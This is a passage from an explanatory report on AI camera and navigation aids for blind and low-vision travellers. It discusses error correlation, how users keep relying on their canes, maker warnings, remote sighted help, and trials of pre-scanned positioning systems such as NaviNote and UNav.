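People flagged nearly five times as many claims with the merged version as with one description, and their flags were more often right. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 78% of flags were right with one description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged version.

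The size of the gain is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues counted the errors participants found, not the share they found, and nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. They also chose ambiguous pictures and told participants to look for unreliable claims. On an easy picture, the same display might lower a user's trust in an accurate description. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the merged version and could have added errors of its own.

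The study shows more clearly what people treat as a warning. When participants had one description, they most often flagged a claim for lack of detail, which is a poor indicator of whether the claim is true. When they had several, inconsistency prompted about 95% of the flags, including some wrong ones. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. An interface needs to present omissions and contradictions differently, because a description that leaves out a detail does not contradict one that includes it.

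Participants ranked four ways of showing how much support a claim had. On average, they preferred naming the models that made the claim, followed by a percentage, no indicator at all, and phrases such as "moderately supported". The percentage was the share of descriptions that agreed, which a listener could easily mistake for the chance that the claim is true. For navigation, naming the evidence would be more informative than naming the model. A traveller would check "the sign reads Dental Practice" differently from "the map lists a dental practice here", because the sign may have been misread and the map may be out of date.

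Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best, and 13 found the list of nine too much to process. Even the summary is long for someone on the move. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that live video does not allow time to read out variations. They suggest marking doubtful claims with a change of pitch, a softer voice or a vibration, but did not test these signals.

A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that the major commercial systems lack reliability cues for each output, according to the news report *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026). They also lack "safety-first hazard interrupts", which would interrupt the device's speech to warn of danger. The two features depend on each other. A doubtful reading of a shop sign can wait, but a possible step ahead may justify interrupting even at low confidence, because the user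 can check it with a cane.

### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Repetition seems a natural substitute for sight. If three photographs produce the same answer, it is tempting to conclude that the answer is right. Suppose that an app labels large panes of glass as either doors or windows and is right about 90% of them. A traveller photographs one pane three times and hears the same label each time. The value of that agreement depends on where the errors come from:

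| Source of the errors | Chance of being right after one photograph | After three matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance faults in each photograph, such as blur | 90% | 99.9% |
| Half from each source | 90% | 94% |
| The pane itself, such as a door with no frame | 90% | 90% |

Agreement between answers is evidence that they are correct only to the extent that their errors are independent. In the first row, the errors are independent. The probability of three correct labels is 0.9³, or 0.729, and the probability of three wrong ones is 0.1³, or 0.001, so matching labels are right 0.729 ÷ 0.730, or about 99.9%, of the time. In the last row, the model gives the same wrong label to every photograph of one pane in ten. If the traveller is standing in front of a frameless door that the model mislabels as a window, even a hundred photographs will all get the same wrong label.

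Users can notice an error when two labels contradict each other. If one photograph gives "door" and the next photograph of the same object gives "window", at least one label is wrong, whatever the cause. The user may still not know which. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* photographed a room with two apps and could not tell from their answers whether an object was a clock or a hat.

Some errors repeat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept miscounting chairs, and Be My AI kept calling a white cane a hiking pole. Asking again about the same photograph can catch only errors caused by randomness in how the model chooses its words. A new photograph from another angle is a better check because it can also remove a reflection or blur, but it does not change the model's tendency to make certain errors.

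A second app can help if it runs a different model. Ten of the 15 people in Chen and colleagues' study had used both Be My AI and ChatGPT, but both rely on OpenAI's models, so checking one against the other may amount to running the same model twice. Models from different companies may also have learned from similar pictures and share some weaknesses. Suppose two apps each mislabel 10% of panes. If their errors are independent, matching labels are right 99% of the time. If both apps are wrong about the same 8% of panes, matching labels are right only 92% of the time, compared with 90% for one app alone. Counting the errors users notice does not reveal this overlap, but developers could measure it by running pairs of apps on the same set of doors.

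Touching a glass pane is a much stronger test of whether it is a door than a check that relies on the photograph or the model, because the user can feel a handle or hinge directly. When a possible door is across the road and out of reach, the most independent source is usually a person who can see it or already knows the building.

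## Relying on an aid that sometimes fails

People rely on a navigation aid when they do something differently because of it, such as walking faster, trying a new route or sweeping the cane less carefully. Reliance differs from trust, which is the willingness to act on an answer. A traveller may distrust an app that reads bus numbers but still rely on it at an empty stop with nobody to ask. Another may trust an obstacle detector completely but keep sweeping the cane out of habit, so a kerb the detector misses does no harm. The danger of an error therefore depends partly on what the person has stopped doing because of the aid.

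### Errors over a whole journey

To illustrate how much the user's own habits matter, suppose a route has 20 hazards and the aid detects each one 95% of the time.

- **Aid alone.** The chance of a trip with no miss is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.
- **Aid and careful cane.** If the cane catches 90% of the misses, only 0.5% of hazards get past both. The chance of a trip with no uncaught hazard is 0.995²⁰, or 90%.
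- **Aid and less careful cane.** If the user sweeps less carefully and the cane catches 60% of the misses, 2% of hazards get past both, and the figure falls to 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

The detector is the same in all three cases. Less careful sweeping alone raises the share of trips with an uncaught hazard from about one in ten to one in three.

The less careful user may still be safer than someone with only a cane, depending on how good the detector is. Suppose that careful sweeping with a cane alone misses 10% of hazards and careless sweeping misses 40%. With the 95% detector, the careless user would miss only 5% × 40%, or 2%. With a detector that missed 25% of hazards, the careless user would miss 10%, the same as with careful sweeping alone, and any worse detector would leave them less safe than before. NavSight's model missed 47% of kerbs in test images. Repeated frames may lower that rate on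 the street, but it would have to fall by about half for this user to be as safe as with careful sweeping alone.

These sums assume that the misses are independent and that the cane is as likely to find a hazard that the camera missed as any other. Lasting causes such as rain break the first assumption, because they affect every hazard on the walk. Suppose that the detector misses 1% of hazards on dry days and 21% on wet days, and that one day in five is wet. The average is still 5%, but the trips look very different:

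| Trips with no uncaught hazard | 5% missed in all weather | Dry days | Wet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 36% | 82% | 1% |
| Aid and careful cane | 90% | 98% | 65% |
| Aid and less careful cane | 67% | 92% | 17% |

Averaged over all days, the aid alone now misses nothing on 66% of trips instead of 36%, because the misses are concentrated on fewer trips. But after a run of good dry walks, the user has reason to sweep less carefully, and that habit becomes dangerous on the first wet day.

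### What makers tell users

Makers deal with this risk largely by telling people to keep using their other aids. Be My Eyes says in *Announcing 'Be My AI'* that Be My AI, a part of its app, is no substitute for a cane, a guide dog or any other aid to safe travel. On its help page, *Using Be My AI*, the company also tells people not to use it for reading medicine doses or for "other safety issues".

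Apple gives a broader warning about Detection Mode, the iPhone Magnifier feature that provides blind and low-vision people with live descriptions of their surroundings. *Get live descriptions of visual information around you with Magnifier on iPhone* tells them not to rely on it "in circumstances where you may be harmed or injured, or for navigation". Google's warning was milder when it launched Lookout. *With Lookout, discover your surroundings with the help of AI* describes the app's labels as a best guess and acknowledges that the app "will not always be 100 percent perfect".

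OKO, an iPhone app from the Belgian company Ayes, uses the camera to detect pedestrian signals at street crossings and reports them with beeps and vibrations. Dezman Jackson, a blind mobility instructor, tried it at several junctions. He writes in *Does OKO Have the Green Light in the Blindness Community?* that Ayes makes users agree that the app is only a supplement to their usual techniques. The company also tells them to use it only in daylight and recommends learning it with a companion.

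The daylight rule is the most useful of these warnings because the user can tell when it applies. A general warning does not help users decide which answers to doubt. Apple's warning also means that the company does not support a likely use of its feature, since a blind person who scans a street with it is probably trying to get somewhere.

Most of these warnings rest on the argument that errors are tolerable because the aid only supplements a cane or dog. That argument holds only if the cane or dog catches what the aid misses, people keep using the cane or dog as they did before, and wrong information from the aid leaves them no worse off than no information.

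### Hazards that a cane or dog misses

The survey by Manduchi and Kurniawan shows how much risk remains with traditional aids. About 93% of its respondents used a cane, a dog or both, and most had years of experience. Yet only 2% of the blind respondents had never hit their head on an unexpected obstacle while walking, and only 8% had never tripped and fallen. About one in seven head-level accidents needed professional treatment, including stitches and dental work for broken teeth. Falls were more likely to cause injury. Of the respondents, 36% reported medical consequences from falls, and 63% of those cases needed professional treatment.

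These accidents happened to people who already had the backup that the argument depends on. Manduchi and Kurniawan did not measure how many hazards a cane finds, so their figures cannot replace the invented 90% in the example. They do show that the hazards a cane misses are not random. Outdoors, people hit their heads on tree branches, poles, signs, construction equipment and trucks. Sweeping the cane more carefully does not help them avoid a branch.

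If 2 of the 20 hazards in the example are branches that the cane cannot find, and the camera finds 95% of branches, the share of trips on which every hazard is caught falls from 90% to 82%, even with careful sweeping. NavSight and the ROD detectors have no category for branches, so neither the camera nor the cane would protect their users from them.

Some people also have no cane or guide dog to rely on when an app fails. Manduchi and Kurniawan cite estimates from the 1990s that about 42% of blind people in the United States used a cane and 2% a guide dog. The figures are old, and many of the people who used neither may seldom have travelled alone, but app makers still cannot assume that every user has a cane.

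An aid that misses a branch leaves users no worse off than before only if they still take the same precautions. After 43% of head-level accidents, respondents changed how they walked, mostly by slowing down and raising an arm to protect their head. Someone who stops raising that arm because an app seems to be detecting obstacles loses a protection that worked for branches.

### Whether people walk as before

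The best evidence that a cane and a camera can work well together comes from Mobilio, a phone app developed at Harvard by Raymond Liu and Patrick Slade. The user wears the phone on the chest, carries a white cane and hears beeps through open-ear headphones. The direction of the beeps shows which way to steer. The app measures how accurately the user follows the beeps and adjusts them to suit that person. According to *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, an announcement by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Liu trained the vision model on pictures taken from a pedestrian's viewpoint. Most public street datasets come from cars, and models trained on them often mislabel the surfaces that walkers use.

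Nine blind people and five with a visual impairment tested Mobilio, all recruited from a centre for the blind near Boston. Each of them walked a planned outdoor path and an indoor obstacle course, once with Mobilio and a cane and once with Google Maps and a cane. The results appear in Nature Asia's *AI smartphone app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026):

| Measure | Mobilio and cane, compared with Google Maps and cane |
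|---|---|
| Time on the outdoor path | 13% less |
| Spoken corrections needed | about 72% fewer |
| Contacts with obstacles, indoor course | 41% fewer |
| Time on the indoor course | about 17% more |

Google Maps does not detect obstacles, so the indoor comparison is close to a test of a cane with and without a camera. The result supports the argument that the camera can supplement the cane, because any loss of care with the cane was too small to cancel the benefit of the beeps. Part of the improvement may have come from walking more slowly, which gives people more time to find obstacles with the cane.

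The aid helped much less in the trial than the invented example would predict. In the example, adding the aid to careful cane use cuts the hazards that get through from 10% to 0.5%, a 95% reduction. In the trial, contacts fell by 41%. Possible reasons include obstacles the camera missed, imperfect responses to the beeps and less thorough cane sweeping. A high detection rate on pictures does not translate directly into avoided collisions.

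People using Mobilio still needed about 28 spoken corrections for every 100 they needed with Google Maps, and a person walking alone would get no corrections. Harvard SEAS describes Mobilio as comparable to a human guide in how consistently it brought people to the destination without major errors, but fourteen people are too few to establish this. A system that failed on 19% of walks would still complete 14 in a row about one time in twenty.

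A short trial also cannot show what people do once the aid is familiar. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use of a suitcase-shaped guide robot. Six blind participants, one with some remaining sight, walked with the robot in a Tokyo science museum during opening hours, for about an hour once a week over three weeks.

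The robot steered itself to a chosen destination while the user held its handle. When something blocked the way, it sent a camera picture to GPT-4o and read out a one-sentence explanation. The user could then wait, deal with the problem themselves, or press a button to make the robot ask people to move or to help, which the researchers call delegation. The researchers staged some blockages with actors, suitcases and a pushchair, and ordinary visitors caused many more. The table shows how often participants chose delegation.

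| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Every participant who began below 100% delegation delegated more by the second week, and only P1 then went back to mostly speaking for himself. He had always wanted to do things as sighted people do, and he used the robot's voice when the museum was too noisy for his own to be heard. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), an earlier study of navigation robots, had stressed how much user involvement matters to blind people. The later results suggest that a single session can underestimate how willing people are to hand over a task.

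The table shows that reliance can change a lot within three hours of walking, in different directions for different people, so it is unsafe to assume that cane use stays constant. Delegation in this study meant letting the robot talk, which is much less risky than letting it find the kerb, and several participants had a good reason to delegate because the robot was louder than they were. The table is therefore not evidence that people became careless about hazards.

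Participants also learned not to act on every alert. In the last week, they acted on between 39% and 57% of the robot's obstacle messages. Doing nothing was often sensible, because several messages could concern the same blockage and the robot frequently found its own way round. P2 learned to recognise the robot's small back-and-forth movements as a search for a path, and waited.

Waiting did not help at one slanted wall, because the sensors detected it only when the robot was too close to get away. The robot got stuck and kept repeating that there was a wall. The message was correct, but participants had to realize that the robot would not free itself this time, then call for help and explain the problem before an actor moved it. Several said afterwards that they would be uncomfortable asking strangers to move such a heavy machine.

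Over the three weeks, participants increasingly felt that they understood their surroundings from the robot's descriptions, but their confidence in deciding what to do in difficult situations did not reliably increase. They did not want the robot for every trip, but said it would be useful in crowded or complicated places such as shopping malls and supermarkets. Guide robots also tend to get stuck in these places, so people who reserve the robot for hard journeys will see it fail more often than its average performance suggests.

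None of this measures cane technique directly. Researchers could measure it by fixing a motion sensor to the cane and comparing the width and rhythm of the sweep before and after several weeks of using an aid. There is some reason to expect a change. Respondents to Manduchi and Kurniawan's survey named inattention, either to their surroundings or to a dog's warnings, among the main causes of falls, and most NavSight users found that the app divided their attention.

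### When wrong information is worse than none

Travellers who do not know what lies ahead slow down, listen, feel with the cane or ask someone. Wrong information is worse than none when it leads them to act mistakenly instead of taking one of these precautions. A false report of a bench rarely does this, but it can happen when NavSight marks a step as pavement, because the traveller then has no reason to check.

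Jackson's experience with OKO shows that even silence can mislead users about whether they have veered. Ayes presents the app as a way to cross in a straight line. It says that the beeps continue while the user walks straight, because the camera stays on the signal, and that if the beeps stop, the user has veered and should adjust until they return. Jackson found it hard to keep the beeps going, although he could tell from the sound of the traffic beside him and where he reached the far pavement that he had crossed more or less straight. He suspected that the hand holding the phone had moved.

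A user can therefore lose the beeps for at least two reasons, either because they have veered and should turn or because their hand has moved and they should keep going. Jackson could rely on the traffic, but a less experienced user who followed the instruction might turn off a straight line in the middle of the road, a mistake caused by the app. This is one instructor's account, but the ambiguity comes from the design and would affect anyone who holds the phone by hand.

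How serious an error is also depends on its consequences for the user. Alharbi and colleagues give the example of a mislabelled bathroom sign, which blind people worry about when they use these apps in unfamiliar places. In text recognition, this is the same kind of mistake as misreading a shop name, but it is much worse for a person who walks into the wrong bathroom as a result, and a cane can't prevent it.

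*Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) asked 41 blind people how acceptable they would find three types of error by an indoor navigation aid. Acceptance varied with the type of error and with the social and physical setting. *Embracing Errors* (Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues, 2017) also examined how the context of use affects which errors blind people accept. Hong and Kacorri describe earlier research which found that people could manage navigation errors in familiar places, but minded them more when they caused embarrassment in front of others. This may be because people have other ways to recover in a familiar place, but recovering does not undo the embarrassment.

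However, acceptance is a poor measure of safety. The 2016 survey asked people to imagine errors, but the most dangerous errors are often those the user does not notice until it is too late. An error that seems tolerable, such as reporting a kerb slightly out of place, may injure someone, while an embarrassing one may be physically harmless. Developers need evidence on both acceptance and safety, because people will stop using an aid that humiliates them and may be hurt by one that wrongly reassures them.

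The museum robot made a social error of this kind when it mistook queues for crowds. A user can ask a crowd to move but should join a queue and wait, so a user who believed the robot could ask a whole queue to stand aside. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4o probably made such errors harder to notice, because they required it to report whether people were in a line or a crowd and forbade phrases such as "I do not know". The researchers forbade these phrases to keep messages short, but such an answer would have prompted the user to ask somebody.

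The supplement argument is therefore stronger for warnings than for outputs that give permission. A warning that something may be ahead prompts the user to check, and if it is wrong, the cane or a moment's pause usually reveals the error. An output such as "the path is clear" or "the signal shows walk" is useful only if the user checks less because of it. The traveller's other skills are then less likely to catch a mistake, so the aid's error rate has to be far lower for these outputs.

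### Calling a sighted person

Remote human help is one fallback when the camera software fails. In Be My Eyes, a user who doubts Be My AI's answer can call a sighted volunteer from the same conversation. The volunteer sees the phone's video and talks to the user for free. Volunteers are members of the public, and many may have no formal training in sight loss, according to Guide Dogs' *Be My Eyes*. Paid services such as Aira use trained agents. In 2018 Aira's plans cost between 50 cents and a dollar a minute, which *A Survey of Mobile Computing for the Visually Impaired* (2018) described as prohibitively expensive for some people. At those prices, a ten-minute call on each of 20 working days would have cost $100 to $200 a month.

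The delay includes both the wait for a volunteer to answer and the length of the call. In a January 2015 review on AppleVis' *Be My Eyes* page, one user reported reaching a volunteer in about a minute. That is a single old report, but someone walking at 1.2 metres per second would cover 72 metres in that time. The call can take much longer. Mike Buckley of Be My Eyes told Hadley, an American organisation that supports people with vision loss, that helping someone find a dog's bone in a very big field took around 15 minutes. Human help therefore suits a traveller who can stand still, for example to find an entrance, but it is too slow to warn of a hazard two steps ahead.

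Trained helpers also will not help at the most dangerous moments. In Australia, orientation and mobility (O&M) specialists who answer Be My Eyes calls work under Guide Dogs NSW/ACT's *Be My Eyes Safety Guidelines* (2026). They will not engage with a caller who is crossing a road, walking on stairs or getting on or off public transport, because talking could distract the caller. They provide visual information but leave decisions to callers, and advise them to keep using a cane or dog throughout. A caller at a kerb could ask where the crossing is, but would have to cross without the specialist's help.

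A person watching the video is a more independent check than a second app, but still depends on the same camera. The specialists see only what the camera shows, and they cannot guide a caller to an unknown place that is out of sight. Be My AI and video calls both need the internet, so a traveller in a station basement with no signal loses both at once. If the call drops in an emergency, the specialist cannot reconnect or send help, because the app keeps callers anonymous. When the picture is too poor to use, the specialist's last resort is to help the caller find somebody nearby to ask.

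## Environments scanned in advance

A recogniser and a remote helper can both use only what the traveller's camera shows. An app can avoid this limit in a pre-scanned environment, which is a place that someone has recorded as a three-dimensional map. A visual positioning system (VPS) finds the camera's position and direction by matching its view to the map, so the app can direct the user to a door that the camera has never pointed at.

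### From a scan to a position

Chen, Aleotti and colleagues (2026), in *NaviNote*, built a voice-controlled phone app that works this way in a public square. Yang and Beheshti (2022), in *UNav*, designed a similar system for indoor and outdoor use. Both follow the same steps:

1. Someone walks through the place with a camera. NaviNote's scan needs a recent phone with a depth sensor, which stores pictures, distances and the phone's movements together. UNav's needs only ordinary video and a floor plan.
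2. Software picks out visual features, which are small, distinctive details such as the corner of a window frame. By comparing where a feature appears in several pictures, it works out the feature's position in three dimensions.
3. The resulting cloud of points has no names, so people or software add them. NaviNote stores the names in a scene graph, a list of objects with their positions, directions and sizes. UNav's mappers line up the points with the floor plan and mark destinations on it.
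4. When a traveller arrives, their phone takes a picture, and software matches its features to those in the map.
5. The software calculates where the camera must have been, and which way it faced, to see those features in that arrangement.

The last step works because the map contains true distances. Suppose a door frame is 1 metre wide on the map and 200 pixels wide in the picture, and the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels. If the camera faces the door squarely, it is 1,000 × 1 ÷ 200 = 5 metres away. From an angle, the nearer edge of the frame looks taller than the farther edge, which shows how far the camera is to one side. Real systems solve for position and direction together from many features, so they can discard matches that don't fit the rest. This calculation is called perspective-n-point, and UNav uses it to find which way the user is facing.

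*Evaluating the efficacy of UNav* (Yang, Tamkittikhun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system's error is less than 1 metre in position and less than 5° in direction. A 5° error amounts to about 0.9 metres at a distance of 10 metres, which could be enough to confuse two neighbouring doors.

A scan removes the limit on range within the area it covers, because the app can give directions to something behind the user or round a corner. It also makes aiming much easier, because the mapped features the camera needs to see can be anywhere in its view. A phone hung on the chest usually sees enough of them. One NaviNote user said "I don't have to look," contrasting this with an app that needs a photograph of the target.

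Navigation with a pre-scanned map depends on someone having scanned the place, the phone finding its position, and the map still being accurate. Positions and labels can also be wrong independently of each other. For example, an app may locate the user correctly but lead them to a litter bin that a mapper labelled as a bench.

### Beacons, wall markers and recorded routes

Other systems also rely on advance preparation but do not match pictures to a scan. For *NavCog3*, Sato, Oh and colleagues (2017) fitted a 21,000-square-metre shopping mall with Bluetooth beacons, which are small radio transmitters. They recommend placing the beacons 7 to 10 metres apart at a height of 2 to 3.5 metres. A machine then recorded each beacon's signal strength at known spots. The phone estimates its position by comparing the signals it receives with these records and tracking the user's steps. The average error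 was 1.65 metres.

The phone does not have to face anything to receive radio signals, but the building's owner has to install and maintain the beacons. Covering the whole mall in an even grid at that spacing would take between 210 and 430 beacons.

Wall markers need a camera but no radio. NaviLens uses coloured codes similar to QR codes. According to *Commute Booster* (2023), phones can read the largest ones at wide angles and from 60 feet (18 metres) away, much farther than PathFinder's 6.5-metre limit for ordinary signs. However, a building needs codes on most of its lifts, doors and direction signs. New York's transit authority had tested NaviLens at one subway station.

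In *Comparative analysis of computer-vision and BLE technology based indoor navigation systems* (2019), ten blindfolded people tried all three kinds of guidance. They sometimes bumped into walls and doors with beacons, but not with the app that read QR codes or the one that recognised places by camera. However, some found it hard to hold the phone in a fixed direction for long.

A phone can also guide someone along a route by measuring their steps and turns. *All the Way There and Back* (Tsai, Elyasi and colleagues, 2024) describes two apps that work with the phone in a pocket. One guides a blind traveller along a set route, and the other records a route and leads the traveller back. Seven blind people each completed three paths with the first app, but on one path it had to be restarted for three of them because of errors in step length. If an app assumes steps of 70 centimetres and the user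 takes steps of 65, its estimate is 5 metres too far ahead after 100 steps.

| Method | Preparation | What the phone needs | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual positioning | Scan the place and name its objects | A view of mapped features | The place changes after the scan |
| Bluetooth beacons | Install beacons and record their signals | Radio reception | Equipment to install and maintain |
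| Wall markers | Put up codes | A code in view | No help between codes |
| Step and turn tracking | Map or walk the route | Motion sensors | Errors build up along the route |

### NaviNote in a London square

Chen and colleagues tested NaviNote in Golden Square, a fenced public square in London measuring about 40 by 40 metres. Scanning the area took 22 minutes. The researchers then labelled its objects by hand, including 20 benches, 26 litter bins and three raised flower beds.

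Participants wore the phone on their chest and listened through earphones, most of which left their ears open. The app gave short instructions such as "2 o'clock, 5 meters" and played a beep that grew louder when they faced the right way. Where possible, it also named an edge to follow, such as the side of a flower bed.

Sixteen blind and low-vision people each walked two routes, one with NaviNote and one with TapTapSee, an app that describes a photograph after 7 to 10 seconds. Each route was about 30 metres long and had two turns. The destination was a stone podium on one route and a litter bin on the other. Researchers described it beforehand and marked it with large text. They varied the order of the apps and routes so that practice would not favour either app. Fourteen people reached the destination with NaviNote and six with TapTapSee.

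| | Reached it with TapTapSee | Did not reach it with TapTapSee |
|---|---|---|
| **Reached it with NaviNote** | 5 | 9 |
| **Did not reach it with NaviNote** | 1 | 1 |

Nine participants succeeded only with NaviNote, and one only with TapTapSee. Participants also found NaviNote less mentally demanding and less frustrating, and they remembered more landmarks after using it. Fourteen considered TapTapSee insufficient for navigation, and some said it gave them directions only by chance.

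The result is strong evidence that continuous guidance from a good map helps people cover the last few metres. It does not show how much the visual positioning contributed, because NaviNote also planned routes, gave spoken guidance without being prompted and left the hands free, and TapTapSee does none of these. A comparison with a passer-by's directions would be a better test of NaviNote's value in daily life.

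The conditions also favoured NaviNote. Hand-labelling avoided errors that automatic labelling might have introduced, and the researchers found the phone's starting position before each trial. The ground was flat, and the square had simple routes and comparatively few objects. Several of the researchers work for Niantic Spatial, which supplies the positioning system.

### Drift and the starting position

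One of the two people who failed with NaviNote stopped about 2 metres from the destination because of drift, the growing gap between a device's estimated position and its real one. Between matches with the map, a phone tracks its own movement using its camera and motion sensors, and small errors add up. For example, if a phone's estimate of its direction is off by 4°, its estimated position will be about 2 metres to one side after 30 metres of walking. A new match with the map can correct this if the match is right.

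A gap of 2 metres is small compared with the errors of satellite positioning in a city, but it is still beyond the reach of a cane. The user still faces a shorter version of the last-few-metres problem and may not realise it. Chen and colleagues observed a high level of trust in NaviNote, even though researchers had told participants to walk as they normally would, for example with a cane, and to treat the app only as an additional reference. They suggest that future apps report how certain the position estimate is and ask users to re-establish their position when the estimate becomes doubtful.

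The other person who failed mistook a similar object nearby for the destination and stopped following the instructions. A description of how the right object feels might have prevented this, but better positioning would not have.

Outside a trial, users also have to find their starting position themselves by slowly sweeping the phone around until the system recognises the place. Eight of the ten participants who tried this succeeded within a minute. If this step and the walk succeed independently at the rates in the study, the chance of completing both is 0.80 × 0.875, or 70%. This estimate is uncertain because few people were tested and users could keep trying after the first minute, but the walk's success rate of 14 out of 16 is higher than an unaided user could expect for the whole task.

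### Answers drawn from a map

After the navigation trial, participants explored the square freely. They could ask NaviNote about their surroundings, tell it to change its settings, and leave notes for other people. GPT-4o interpreted each request and passed it to smaller models that searched the object map, the notes, the camera picture or the internet. Chen and colleagues checked the responses to all 605 requests, which they call questions:

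| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 501 (82.8%) |
| Partly correct | 13 (2.2%) |
| Wrong | 34 (5.6%) |
| Speech recognised wrongly | 39 (6.5%) |
| No answer | 18 (3.0%) |

Only one of the 34 wrong answers was a hallucination. In 17, the system failed to retrieve relevant information, for instance by searching for notes about history in general when the user had asked about the history of a statue. It sent the question to the wrong model in six, lost track of the conversation in five, and retrieved the wrong information in another five, such as coordinates from its own graphics software instead of real-world positions.

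The software could therefore give a wrong answer even with a good map, because it still had to find the right entry. These errors can be as hard to notice as a misread sign. In the one hallucination, the app misidentified the person the statue depicted, and a participant believed it. Chen and colleagues propose including the source with each answer, such as the internet or another user's note, which would help people decide what to check.

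The figures cannot show whether NaviNote is more accurate than VisionPal, because many of NaviNote's queries were commands or requests for notes, while VisionPal's were questions about photographs. NaviNote was slow to respond, taking 10.8 seconds on average. This did not delay its turn-by-turn guidance, because the phone generated those instructions itself.

### UNav against spoken directions

The UNav trial made a comparison closer to everyday life, between using UNav and following directions that a trained companion gave at the start of the walk. Yang and colleagues scanned seven buildings and their surroundings on a university campus in Thailand, about 92,900 square metres in all. They recruited 20 people with impaired vision and analysed results from 19. Participants walked unfamiliar routes of 50 to 200 metres once with each method, which gave 40 usable pairs of walks.

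| Average per route | UNav | Spoken directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 100% | 97.5% |
| Distance walked ÷ best route | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| Wrong turns | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| Cane contacts with obstacles | 3.40 | 4.91 |
| Total time | 155 s | 185 s |
| Time standing still | 6.4 s | 19.9 s |
| Number of stops | 1.26 | 2.63 |
| Requests for help | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| Walking speed | 0.75 m/s | 0.80 m/s |

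UNav did better on every measure except walking speed. NYU Langone Health, one of the institutions behind it, describes eight of the nine results as statistically superior. The trial paper reports seven, because success rates in both conditions were too close to 100% to test for a difference.

UNav guided participants almost perfectly, but they also had human help. In both conditions, companions walked a metre away, answered questions, and told participants when they had gone more than 3 metres in the wrong direction. The spoken directions gave the whole route at once, so participants had to remember it. A traveller who can ask again halfway would probably do better. Fewer cane contacts are also not always an improvement, because cane users touch things to keep track of where they are.

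The order of the walks also matters. In 25 of the 40 pairs, participants used UNav second, on a route they had just walked. Yang and colleagues found that UNav was 40 seconds faster than spoken directions when it came second, but only 2.7 seconds faster when it came first. They suggest that UNav helped people learn the route, which then made them faster without it. Practice could produce the same pattern. If a second walk saves the same time with either method, UNav itself saves (40 + 2.7) ÷ 2, or about 21 seconds, and practice saves about 19. The researchers acknowledge that they would need people to walk a route twice with spoken directions to separate the two explanations.

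UNav was also slow to give instructions. Participants wore a chest camera connected to a computer in a backpack, which sent pictures to a server and received instructions an average of 3.6 seconds later. At their walking speed, participants would cover 2.7 metres in that time, so an instruction could arrive after the turn it described. Because the backpack system weighed about 4 kilograms, the trial provides little evidence about how comfortable the phone version is to use. New York University and several of the authors have a financial interest in UNav.

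### Leaving the route with an accurate position

UNav's users still took a wrong turn on about half of their routes. Studies of NavCog help explain how people go wrong even when an app locates them accurately. In *How Context and User Behavior Affect Indoor Navigation Assistance for Blind People*, Guerreiro, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) studied videos of 13 blind people following NavCog in one experiment and eight in another.

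Several errors came from the timing or wording of instructions. When two turns were only about 3 metres apart, fast walkers could pass the second while the app was still announcing it. People who had once turned too late began looking for openings early, and took the wrong corridor if two junctions were close together. Cane users often turned too far when told to make a slight turn. In one case, this led a woman to a door she thought was part of the route. In open spaces, people veered off course because they had no wall to follow.

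*Turn right*, an analysis of how 11 blind people followed NavCog through a shopping mall, found that they turned 17° too far on average. An error of that size puts a walker 2.9 metres to one side after 10 metres in a straight line. NavCog3 corrects users who stray 6 metres from the route, which would take about 20 metres of walking at that angle. A shorter limit would catch the error sooner but would also interrupt people whose measured position or direction was slightly wrong.

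In Sato and colleagues' study, participants in the shopping mall made 93.8% of 260 turns successfully. At that rate, a person would have a 68% chance of making every turn correctly on a six-turn route, if the errors are independent. Many mistakes are easy to recover from, and Guerreiro and colleagues saw most cane users in corridors quickly find the right path by feeling for an opening. They recommend that apps announce closely spaced turns together and tell users when they have turned too far. These measures would help with any positioning system, including visual ones.

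### Coverage, cost and privacy

Visual positioning works only in places that someone has already scanned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is still limited and recommend that apps switch smoothly to satellite positioning elsewhere. Niantic collects scans from volunteers, including through the game Pokémon GO, and covers popular places well. Its scans are therefore more useful for visiting a famous square than for visiting a medical centre, where Saha and colleagues' respondents most often got lost.

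GoodMaps, a commercial navigation app, uses satellite positioning outdoors and three-dimensional maps indoors. Yang and colleagues write that its indoor maps require expensive laser-scanning equipment, whereas their own system, UNav, needs only a video walk-through. They estimate that their software then takes about five minutes to map an area the size of a New York City block. Because they have an interest in UNav, building owners choosing on cost would need to compare actual quotations.

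At NaviNote's rate of 22 minutes for 45 by 45 metres, scanning a square kilometre would take about 180 hours, not including the time to label objects. Running the system also costs money. UNav's developers calculate that one graphics processor can serve about seven users at once without slowing down, so a large station with 70 simultaneous users would need ten. Neither the UNav trial paper nor the NaviNote paper reports a price per building or how often a place needs rescanning.

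Users' own cameras could keep scans up to date. UNav's developers describe adding pictures taken on users' journeys to the map, and Chen and colleagues suggest doing the same with users' consent, or collecting scans from drones and delivery robots. Collecting more pictures this way also means recording more passers-by and private places.

NYU Langone Health says that UNav anonymises each photograph before sending it to the server. This can protect people in the picture, but the server still has to determine the user's location and destination. A stored series of such requests could reveal regular visits to a clinic or a place of worship, even if every face were blurred. The service's operator therefore needs rules for how long it keeps locations as well as pictures. Tracking steps with the phone in a pocket avoids photographing anyone.

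### Mapping a room during the search

Making the map on the spot is one way to cope with limited coverage. *Touvigation* describes an iPhone app that maps a room while a blind user looks for something in it. The phone hangs on the user's chest and measures distances with a laser sensor.

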